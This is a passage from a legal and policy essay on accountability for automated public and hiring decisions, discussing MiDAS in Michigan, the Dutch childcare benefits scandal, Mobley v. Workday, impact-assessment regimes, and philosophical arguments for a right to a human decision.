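The most convincing reply is to test the software and its reviewers as a single system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the causes of failure often lie outside the reviewer's control, so examining only the reviewer's work would miss them. Crootof and colleagues point to American railway safety rules as a model. Designers of automatic train controls must allow for a driver's limited memory and attention, give timely feedback about what the system is doing, and record their assumptions about human performance so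 that inspectors can check them against experience. The rules also limit the number of colours on a display. They are expensive to follow and apply to machines that can kill people. No specialised regulator does the same for welfare software.

A benefits agency could still test its reviewers at lower cost. Green recommends laboratory tests with ordinary people and then with the officials who will use the system, followed by monitoring of the officials' overrides for racial disparities. The agency could also mix claims whose correct answers it already knows into an officer's queue and count the errors she catches, which would show whether she catches closer to 20% or 80% of them. As software improves, an officer who meets one error in every 100 files is likely to stop looking, and the planted claims would give her a reason to continue.

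### The duty to inquire

English public law may already oblige authorities to do some of this. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), Samiul Huq relies on a 1976 House of Lords decision, *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside*. Tameside council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools. After an election, the new council decided to keep them, which meant choosing pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan, but he lost the case. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could choose the pupils adequately without the teachers.

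Huq argues that when an official relies significantly on AI, reasonable steps include checking both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain where its key data came from or how good the data is.

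In the example of the 1,000 claims, a council that had never asked how often the software was wrong would be open to legal challenge even if its officer had read every file. The duty has an advantage over the rules on solely automated decisions because it applies even when a person makes the decision. It also falls on the authority, which can test the system once for everybody, and does not depend on one officer's vigilance.

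But courts apply the duty leniently. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority primarily decides what to investigate. Even if more inquiries would have been sensible, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. This test is named after an older case, *Wednesbury*. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

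Paul Craig, in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Administrative Law*, doubts that this test is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests stricter review where the technology puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is sufficient. He argues that the more an official relies on a recommendation, the more a rational decision depends on the system's reliability, so the test already requires the authority to find out more about it.

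The difference between Huq and Craig would matter if a council relied on a vendor's brochure promising 95% accuracy and tested nothing itself. Huq could argue that no reasonable authority would stop people's benefits on that basis, but a cautious judge might reply that testing would have been desirable and that failing to test was not irrational. Craig's approach would let the judge ask directly whether the evidence was good enough. English courts already examine decisions that limit human rights more closely, so this would be familiar to them, though judges would have to assess technical evidence that they may not understand well. Craig's approach gives claimants a better chance in doubtful cases, but courts could adopt Huq's argument more easily now.

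On either approach, a successful claimant may win only a fresh decision, which the council can make after proper inquiries. She also has to find out that software flagged her, and Article 22C does not require the council to tell her if an officer took a meaningful part in the decision.

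## Who answers for a wrong automated decision

A claimant who wins a new decision in court may still not know who made the mistake or who will compensate her for her losses. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, describes accountability as a relationship in which a party explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, is judged by it and bears the consequences. When software is involved, the party that can explain the decision is often not the one that can be made to pay compensation.

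| Party | What it can explain | What may protect it from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Official or manager | What he considered in this case, if anything | Legal immunity, or an employer who pays for him |
| Public agency | Why it automated the decision and which rule it chose | Limits on suing the state |
| Company using the software | Why it uses the software and who checks the results | Applicants rarely learn enough to sue |
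| Vendor | How the software produces its results | Contract terms, and no direct dealings with the applicant |
| Legislature | Why the law is as strict as it is | Courts seldom award damages for a bad statute |

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that keep learning after they leave the factory will cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. People are responsible for a machine, he reasoned, only if they can predict and control it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict and control a machine that changes its own rules as it learns.

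In most of the leading cases, the error can be traced to a human decision. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 because somebody had decided that it should. An agency that uses a statistical model also chooses to rely on it, and can measure how often it is wrong. A more common difficulty is that many people are involved, which Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She also pointed out that software companies claim the rights of owners while their licences disclaim responsibility for defects.

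In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Commentators concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given the pilots little practice for that situation. A benefits officer who signs hundreds of computer-generated fraud findings a week is in a similar position.

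Lawyers have a reply to both worries. An employer answers for mistakes its staff make at work even if it did nothing wrong itself, and replacing the staff with software should not change that. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Similarly, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber without needing to find out which employee had written the rules for blocking drivers.

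This is a good answer to the question of who pays, but it does not ensure that anyone explains what happened. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) treats the lack of an explanation as a separate gap. "Always" is also too strong for governments, which can limit when people may sue them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The 93% error rate of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, comes from a first, partial review of the 53,633 cases the system flagged between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

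The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published that August, reports the full review of 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that a person had reviewed. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive. So MiDAS often found a real overpayment and then wrongly treated it as fraud, which carried heavy penalties. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, so nearly all the corrections depended on the agency reopening its own files.

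The agency promised $20.8 million in refunds. MIRS News Service reports that the money came partly from the unemployment trust fund and partly from a fund of penalties and interest. To some extent, then, the state was returning penalties it should never have collected. The penalty fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

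Suing for anything more than a refund was harder. Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants went to federal court in 2017. They could not claim damages from the state there, because the Supreme Court had held in 1989, in another Michigan case, that a state is not a "person" under the statute that allows such suits. So they sued 19 members of the agency's staff and three contractors, including SAS, which had also calculated Houston's teacher scores.

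The lawsuit did reveal how the agency had run MiDAS. *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in 2021, describes the testimony of Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had headed the agency's policy group. Geskey said he had advised against the decision trees that produced fraud findings, and that his advice "went unheeded". He was a defendant, so he had reason to remember it that way. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, whose name appeared on the notices, said she had been unaware of any problems. The record did not show whether Geskey had warned her or her predecessor. Two vendors, FAST and CSG, argued that as private companies they could not have violated constitutional rights, but Judge David Lawson rejected this defence.

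American officials have qualified immunity, which means that a plaintiff can win damages from them only if earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. In 2019 the federal appeals court refused the officials immunity on the central claim. According to the summary in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the plaintiffs had alleged that the agency ended people's benefits and seized their money without giving them a chance to respond. By June 2023 Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that none of the four had lost benefits they were still receiving, and that the agency had sent each of them notices long before it took any money.

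The appeals court's second ruling, printed as FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, gave the last two supervisors immunity because no earlier case matched those facts. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and claims against the two vendors were still pending. Sparing the supervisors has some merit, since a damages award against two individuals for a project of that size would look a lot like Elish's crumple zone. But the first people harmed by a new kind of system will seldom find an earlier case like theirs, so the rule gives them very little chance of overcoming immunity.

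Grant Bauserman instead sued the agency itself in state court in 2015, relying on Michigan's own constitution. The state argued that nobody could claim damages for a breach of that constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could do so when they had no other adequate remedy, and the state agreed that October to pay $20 million. The organisation answered for MiDAS, as the lawyers' reply predicts, but refunds took two to four years, damages took seven, and public funds covered both. Before that, the claimants took the blame that Elish expected to fall on an operator, because the agency treated them as criminals for its own error.

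### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch affair involved more money and had greater political effects. About 69,000 people asked the government to recognise them as victims, and it has accepted more than 40,000. Under the all-or-nothing repayment rule, a family that had received €10,000 in a year could owe all of it if it could not prove that it had paid €300 of its own share of the childcare costs.

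Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model, used from 2013, that learned from past cases and scored applications for the chance that they contained errors. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being told why the model had picked them. The model therefore influenced which families came under suspicion, and people without Dutch nationality were more likely to be among them. Officials and judges applied the repayment rule, which determined what happened next. The authority's anti-fraud teams also pursued families without using the model, for example by stopping payments to everyone who used a particular childminding agency.

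The institutions that should have judged the authority were slow to do so. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Parents who asked for their files that year received largely blacked-out pages. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry found fault with the legislature, the government and the courts.

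The consequences were considerable, but they rarely reached the people who had made the choices. Two months after the cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election, and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In both cases, one part of the state paid another.

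Compensation mattered far more to the families. The government set aside €500 million in 2020 and later promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By 2022 it expected the whole operation to cost more than €5 billion, and the estimate has risen since. A parent does not have to show that the model selected her, which makes claiming easier. It also means she can receive the money without learning why the authority suspected her.

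### Bias that nobody intended

Michigan and the Netherlands each had one agency that clearly made the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the company that built the software says its customers decide. The applicants rely on a part of discrimination law that does not require intent, and they do not claim to know what any recruiter was thinking.

American lawyers call it disparate impact. The power company in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) required a high-school diploma and two tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to doing the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. A plaintiff must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity between groups. The employer can then try to justify the practice.

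Suppose software forwards 300 of 1,000 younger applicants to a recruiter, but only 180 of 1,000 applicants over 40. The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's, well below the 80% that federal agencies treat as a rough warning sign. The software may not use age at all, since a graduation year or a long work history can stand in for it. In an age case, the employer can still win by showing that the software relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as recent experience with a particular tool. In a race or sex case, the employer faces a stricter test and must show that the criterion is related to the job and necessary for the business. EU and British law treat unintended bias in a similar way and call it indirect discrimination.

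This makes the law well suited to statistical models, because nobody has to find intent in the model or read its code. But it requires data on many applicants, and in the United States the federal government has largely stopped collecting and using such evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes an executive order of April 2025 that told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Private plaintiffs may still rely on it, so enforcement now depends more on cases like Mobley's.

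### The vendor as the employer's agent

American discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves. Rejecting applicants is such a job, and the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that Workday's software rejected them. Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reviewing résumés. Otherwise, a firm that would be liable for applying a biased rule by hand could escape liability by selling the same rule as a program.

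Lin tested Workday's position with an imaginary vendor that knowingly uses its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers' knowledge. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. If the vendor could not be liable either, Lin wrote, apparently no one would be liable for intentional discrimination. The applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact, but each applicant would have to prove a separate case against every employer, while the vendor that built the filter would face no claim.

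Lin dismissed the claims that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose, because knowing about a harmful effect does not amount to intending it. She let the disparate impact claims continue.

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people have to join individually. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only substantial allegations that a common policy had affected them all, and the main effect of the ruling was that others would be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways and that the group might run to "hundreds of millions" of people. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. In her view, the question of whether the system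 disadvantages people over 40 was the same for everyone. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Two rulings in 2026 widened the case. In March, as HR Dive reports, Lin held that job applicants as well as employees can bring age claims based on disparate impact, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had ruled otherwise. In June she let people rejected in other states pursue claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also let a claim proceed that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of illness or disability. Workday says its technology considers only qualifications.

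In September the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring their other claims as class actions. In November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not.

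That comparison would be damaging if it used success rates, but a list of rejections is weak evidence either way. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024. With roughly one offer for every 13 applications, rejection is the usual result with or without AI. Workday's first argument is more serious, since someone the software never scored has no claim against its maker.

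Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and no applicant has received compensation. The case has forced Workday to describe some of its tools, including one that rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If Lin dissolves the collective after the hearing in March 2027, its members would have to sue individually, and few could afford to.

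Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

### Registers, audits and impact assessments

In all three cases people had lost money or work before anyone had to explain the system. Governments have therefore tried to make organisations account for their software earlier. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, partly because of the childcare scandal. British departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

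New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students look for the results at 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool has enough influence to be covered. City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem, but a state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

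In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case about police use of live facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal went further and treated the failure to check for bias as unlawful in itself. Public authorities in Britain have a statutory duty to consider equality, and the police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that the police could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, which Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to do.

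Canada has the most developed rule of this kind for government. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since April 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Independent experts must review systems at the second level and above, and departments must give people fuller notice and explanation as the level rises.

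Departments score their own systems, and a score above 50% puts a system in the third level. If the department has taken most of the listed precautions, such as consulting outside experts and testing for bias, it may reduce the score by 15%. A system that scores 55% then drops to the second level, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The precautions reduce risk, but a wrong refusal is just as serious for the person who receives it.

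The public evidence on compliance is not encouraging. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden of Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government. At about the same time, the government's website listed 18 impact assessments. Many of the 303 tools probably fall outside the directive because they do not help to decide anything about a person, so the true shortfall is smaller than the gap between these two figures. But the department again judges whether a tool is covered. The immigration department, for example, has maintained that Chinook, which officers use to process visa applications in bulk, does not make or recommend decisions. In November 2025 the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, which gives outsiders a better list to compare with the assessments.

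The directive is an internal policy, so a department that ignores it answers to the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that issued it, and a refused applicant cannot sue for the breach itself. MiDAS would probably have belonged in the third level under the directive's criteria, because a fraud finding can affect someone for years. An official would then have had to decide every case. Michigan was already subject to a similar rule. In September 2015, after MiDAS had been making fraud findings for almost two years, the US Department of Labor told the agency that federal law required a complete investigation before any finding of fraud and did not allow an automated system to make one.

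## Whether people have a right to a human decision

MiDAS's frequent errors were reason enough to object to it. But some legal scholars think a claimant would be entitled to have a person decide her case even if Michigan replaced MiDAS with software that made fewer mistakes than the agency's staff, gave a true and specific explanation of every finding, and let people appeal.

A right to a human decision has to rest on more than accuracy. If the state owes people a human decision only because officials make fewer mistakes than software, that duty ends once software makes fewer mistakes than officials. The right also has to require more than human involvement, because people already design every model, choose its training data and set its goal, as the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision*. On his reading, the right means something only if a person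 considers the individual case after the software has classified it.

### Dignity

The best-known argument starts from Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means:

1. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
2. It does so if it decides something important about her and nobody considers her case.
3. When software decides alone, nobody considers her case.
4. Therefore a person must make the important decisions.

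Few people dispute that the state must respect human dignity, and in 2006 the German Constitutional Court relied on that principle to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. But refusing someone a benefit is much less serious than killing her, and Huq doubts that a refusal degrades her more when software makes the decision. When a person decides, a welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her. Users of a therapy chatbot have said that it is easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged", and Huq suggests that software might spare welfare recipients some of the stigma too.

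Defenders of the dignity argument can rightly reply that the claimant should get a courteous official instead of a contemptuous one, but this doesn't show that she must have an official at all. If she would rather not discuss her marriage with a stranger, the state does not degrade her by respecting her wish. Dignity is therefore a better reason for offering people a human decision than for imposing one. Austria's draft law comes close to this approach, since it would let people choose a human decision at the start.

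Huq also argues that the people who built the system did consider the claimant, because they thought about cases like hers and wrote their reasons into it in advance. But they considered types of case, as legislators do, and nobody would say that the Australian Parliament considered Joseph Pintarich's tax debt when it passed the tax acts. Huq's argument works only where the law leaves nothing about the individual to consider.

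Some philosophers think that respect for persons favours automated decisions. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the idea that people are free and equal when nobody dominates them. A claimant has to please an official who decides at his discretion, but not software that applies a published rule. Someone still controls the software, but it is harder for that person to use it to reward a friend or punish a claimant who was rude.

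Huq finds the demand for individual justice more persuasive when the state is assigning blame for something in the past. He illustrates the point with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

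Suppose that 90% of claims with certain features are fraudulent, and software penalises a woman because her claim has those features. It would have penalised her even if she had been honest. Huq accepts that such evidence is a poor basis for deterrence, since people have less reason to be honest if honesty makes no difference. But he thinks only the state has an interest in deterrence, so the woman cannot base a right on it. He adds that software can examine evidence about an individual, and that officials often generalise. He is right that software can read a bank statement, so the complaint is about the kind of evidence and applies equally to an official who relies on the 90% figure. His claim that only the state has an interest in deterrence is less convincing, because an honest claimant has a strong interest in a system under which her honesty can protect her from a fraud penalty.

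### Role-reversibility

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a more political argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019):

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be exposed to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A judge or juror could one day stand in the dock, but a program could not.
3. Therefore programs should not judge people, at least in some fields, such as criminal justice.

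Henderson and Brennan-Marquez stress in a later essay, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), that this reason would hold even if machines became better judges "in every utilitarian sense". A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, adds that a machine cannot experience punishment. A program that sentenced a man to ten years could never serve such a sentence itself.

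Human judges could not always find themselves in the position of the people they judge. An official who refuses an asylum claim is usually a citizen, and no government can deport him to the country the applicant fled. A judge who hears eviction cases may own her house outright. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that the same law need only apply to both people, however unlikely they are to change places. That answer works for evictions and criminal trials but not for asylum, where the law treats citizens and foreigners differently. Anyone who accepts their premise must either condemn all asylum decisions by citizens or limit the argument to fields where the same rules apply to both people.

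Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, questions the principle itself, arguing that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end is presumably to stop judges from imposing on others what they would never accept for themselves. A program has no privileges to protect, and although the legislators who set the penalties do, they would remain subject to those penalties. If this were the only point of role-reversibility, we could replace the judge and keep the benefit.

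The best reply is that the fact that she could be judged too also affects how a judge sees the person in front of her. A juror may look at a defendant and think that, with worse luck, she might have done the same. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that this thought makes mercy possible.

### Mercy and moral responsibility

Mercy means sparing someone all or part of a penalty she deserves. If she didn't deserve the penalty, sparing her would be justice. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains that legal rules can therefore never fully account for mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez conclude that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle.

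The claim that software cannot show mercy in the strict sense has some merit. A programmer could make software lenient, for example by having it cut every tenth prison sentence by a year or learn from past cases when judges relented. But the first method would be a lottery, and the second would produce a policy that defence lawyers would soon cite as a ground for leniency. The distinction may not matter to a prisoner who is released a year early.

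Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope for it cannot support a right. But a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it. An American prisoner may petition the president for a pardon, although the president is free to refuse. British Oxygen was likewise entitled to a hearing on its request for a grant for gas cylinders, but not to the grant itself. The hope for mercy therefore supports a right to put a plea to somebody who is able to grant it.

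A second difficulty is that judges show mercy unevenly. Federal judges in the United States had to follow sentencing guidelines, which set a range of years according to the offence and the defendant's record, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Huq cites research showing that the differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. To protect defendants from unusually severe judges, a legislature could let judges reduce a computed sentence but never increase it, although white defendants might still receive more of the reductions.

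The argument about mercy is related to one about who bears responsibility for punishment. A prison sentence condemns a person as well as confining him. Condemnation seems to require someone who can mean it and answer for it, and a program can do neither. *AI is showing up in court cases*, a Cobb County Courier essay on juries, cites the historian Whitman's suggestion that requiring unanimous verdicts gave jurors "moral comfort" by letting them share a heavy responsibility. On this view, jurors' struggle with doubt helps make the verdict legitimate, so a faster procedure without it would lose some of that legitimacy.

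The criminal code condemns types of act, so somebody must still judge that a particular defendant committed one and how much he is to blame. This answers the objection that the state condemns through the code and a program would only deliver the message. A stronger objection is that, in practice, a judge who takes guilty pleas all morning may struggle over very few of them. The argument from responsibility counts against those courts as well as against machines.

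Solove and Matsumi (2024) make a related point about decisions outside the criminal courts. They argue that automated systems rely heavily on what people can count, and that this changes the nature of the decision. They also think that deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations for which algorithms are not ready and may never be. Whether algorithms are ready depends on the state of the technology. A model that reads letters and discusses a claimant's reasons is less confined to numbers than the scoring systems that prompted much of this literature. The argument from responsibility does not depend on how good the technology is, because it would apply even to a program whose moral judgements were excellent.

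### The case for the better decider

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that it does not matter who or what decides a case. He proposes to evaluate a judge by the quality of its opinions, regardless of how it produced them. He calls his test the John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and, for example, ten average human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing which were the program's. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. It would not need to match the best judges, because the courts it would join are not staffed by them.

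Volokh uses persuasion as the criterion only for questions of law. He would test a program's fact-finding on cases in which the testers already know what happened.

He would introduce AI judges gradually. Courts would first use AI to draft opinions for judges. If the judges almost never had to correct the drafts, it would make sense to promote the AI to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate whose work no longer needs checking. He accepts that this would require a constitutional amendment for the US federal courts and many state courts. He would also require AI judges to give written reasons for more of their rulings than human judges do, because they have no personal reputation for people to rely on.

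One objection is that a skilful writer can persuade experts of a wrong conclusion. Volokh answers that the panel must accept the result, not just admire the argument, and that the people who choose human judges are equally fallible. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to a program that accurately predicts what a good judge would decide, because its predictions would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, which are not reasons for deciding a case. Volokh would reply that if the opinions are consistent with the law, it doesn't matter whether the program "really" follows rules. This is convincing for cases that resemble those in the test. The method matters more for a new kind of dispute, because the panel has no record of how well the program decides such cases.

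Volokh is more worried about hacking and about litigants who exploit glitches. This seems right, because a phrase that sways one human judge helps a lawyer in one courtroom, while a phrase that sways the program could work in every court that uses it.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, aims a similar argument at textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute and leave policy to the legislature. He imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI decides the cases. People could also ask the model whether something they planned to do was legal, which few citizens can learn from a court today. Kieffaber argues that if a judge's job is only to read the text, textualists should welcome a model that reads it better, and those who refuse are not really textualists. They could reply that someone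 also has to take responsibility for enforcing the text against a person, but that argument doesn't follow from any theory of how to read statutes.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which means, at a minimum, one from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets the industry's usual standards. He argues from American due process, which guarantees only a procedure with an acceptable overall risk of error, not a correct result for each person. Human review of individual cases can raise that risk. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines that most people who challenge low grades are wealthy parents whose children deserved those grades, and that some of these parents succeed.

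In a hypothetical example, software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Half of those 50 people appeal, as do 200 of the 950 who were rightly refused. Officials accept 80% of the valid appeals, but also 15% of the invalid ones, because they cannot always tell a false story from a true one. They correct 20 mistakes and make 30 new ones, so 60 of the final decisions are wrong instead of 50.

But the number of people wrongly refused has fallen from 50 to 30. If wrongly refusing someone is more than one and a half times as bad as wrongly paying someone, the appeals are worth having. Many people would accept that ratio in welfare cases, but Huq points out that in bail cases, releasing the wrong person may lead to a violent crime.

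His preference for repairing the system over reviewing individual cases also leaves open who will make the agency carry out the repairs. In Idaho, officials knew that their budget tool needed recalibrating every year and did nothing until people with reduced budgets sued. Individual complaints may be an inefficient way to correct errors, but they are often how outsiders discover that a system is badly calibrated.

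The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates Huq's proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which he says include much of what courts do, and he expected this to remain so for the foreseeable future. His disagreement with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson over criminal sentences is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. It would become a real dispute if software could make sound moral judgements, because Huq's limit on machine decisions would no longer apply while theirs still would.

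### Four decisions

A driver doesn't need a person to issue her parking fine when a camera records her car in a bus stop and the law fixes the penalty. The fixed rule has already excluded almost everything she might want to add, a point Huq makes about speed limits. The fine hardly condemns her, and an official who copied the camera's result would show her no extra respect. But if she stopped because her passenger was having a seizure, she needs a way to say so and somebody able to cancel the fine.

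A refusal of medical cover can be far more serious, but the moral arguments for a human decision give a patient little help. She has paid for insurance and is claiming what the policy promises, not asking for mercy, and nobody is blaming her for anything. She mainly needs a correct answer about whether the treatment is necessary, so if software is more accurate than the insurer's doctors, insisting on the doctors may harm her. The best reasons for involving a doctor are practical, because he can telephone her own physician and he risks his licence if he signs refusals carelessly.

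Whether a dismissal calls for a human decision depends on the reason for it. When a company closes a department and selects people by length of service, software that applies the formula may be fairer than a manager with favourites. The case for a human decision is stronger when the employer accuses a worker of theft or laziness, because the worker may have an explanation that no record contains. Role-reversibility also has some force, since managers can lose their jobs too. California's SB 947, the 2026 act that bars employers from relying solely on software for discipline and dismissal, suits these accusations better than layoffs by length of service.

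All the arguments for a human decision apply to a prison sentence, which condemns the defendant, requires someone to weigh his blame, and is where pleas for mercy matter most. Huq thinks that the constitutional right to a jury trial probably rules out a machine verdict on guilt in the United States. The difficult case is a defendant who would prefer the machine. Suppose that software gives shorter and more consistent sentences than the judge assigned to him, who is known to be severe. If the right to a human judge exists for his benefit, he should be able to waive it, much as American defendants can often waive a jury. He cannot waive it if the right exists because the public should not imprison anyone unless a person takes responsibility for doing so. The second reason seems stronger for prison, although it means that some defendants will serve longer sentences than the software would have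 given them.

### Decisions the law reserves for people

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act allows AI to support judges but states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital is not binding, and the act's articles contain no such rule. They classify software that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, which means it is allowed under certain conditions. A member state that wanted a program to decide small debt claims would therefore face greater legal obstacles from Article 22 of the GDPR and the human right to an independent tribunal than from the AI Act.

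In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), Colombia's Corte Constitucional considered a judge's use of ChatGPT. A mother had sued a health insurer for charging fees for her autistic son's care. On appeal, a labour judge ruled for the boy and included in his judgment questions he had put to ChatGPT, with its answers. The court accepted this because the judge had already reached his decision and given his reasons, so the chatbot had not replaced him. According to CMS's *The Constitutional Court of Colombia pronounces* (2024), this was the court's first ruling on generative AI in such proceedings. Herrera (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colombian Judicial System*, says that judicial independence, impartiality and due process were at stake.

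Under the principles the court set out, judges who use such tools must disclose the use, check the answers and never let the tool replace human reasoning. The court also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to send the ruling to every court in the country, and Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024) produced a plain-language guide to the ruling.

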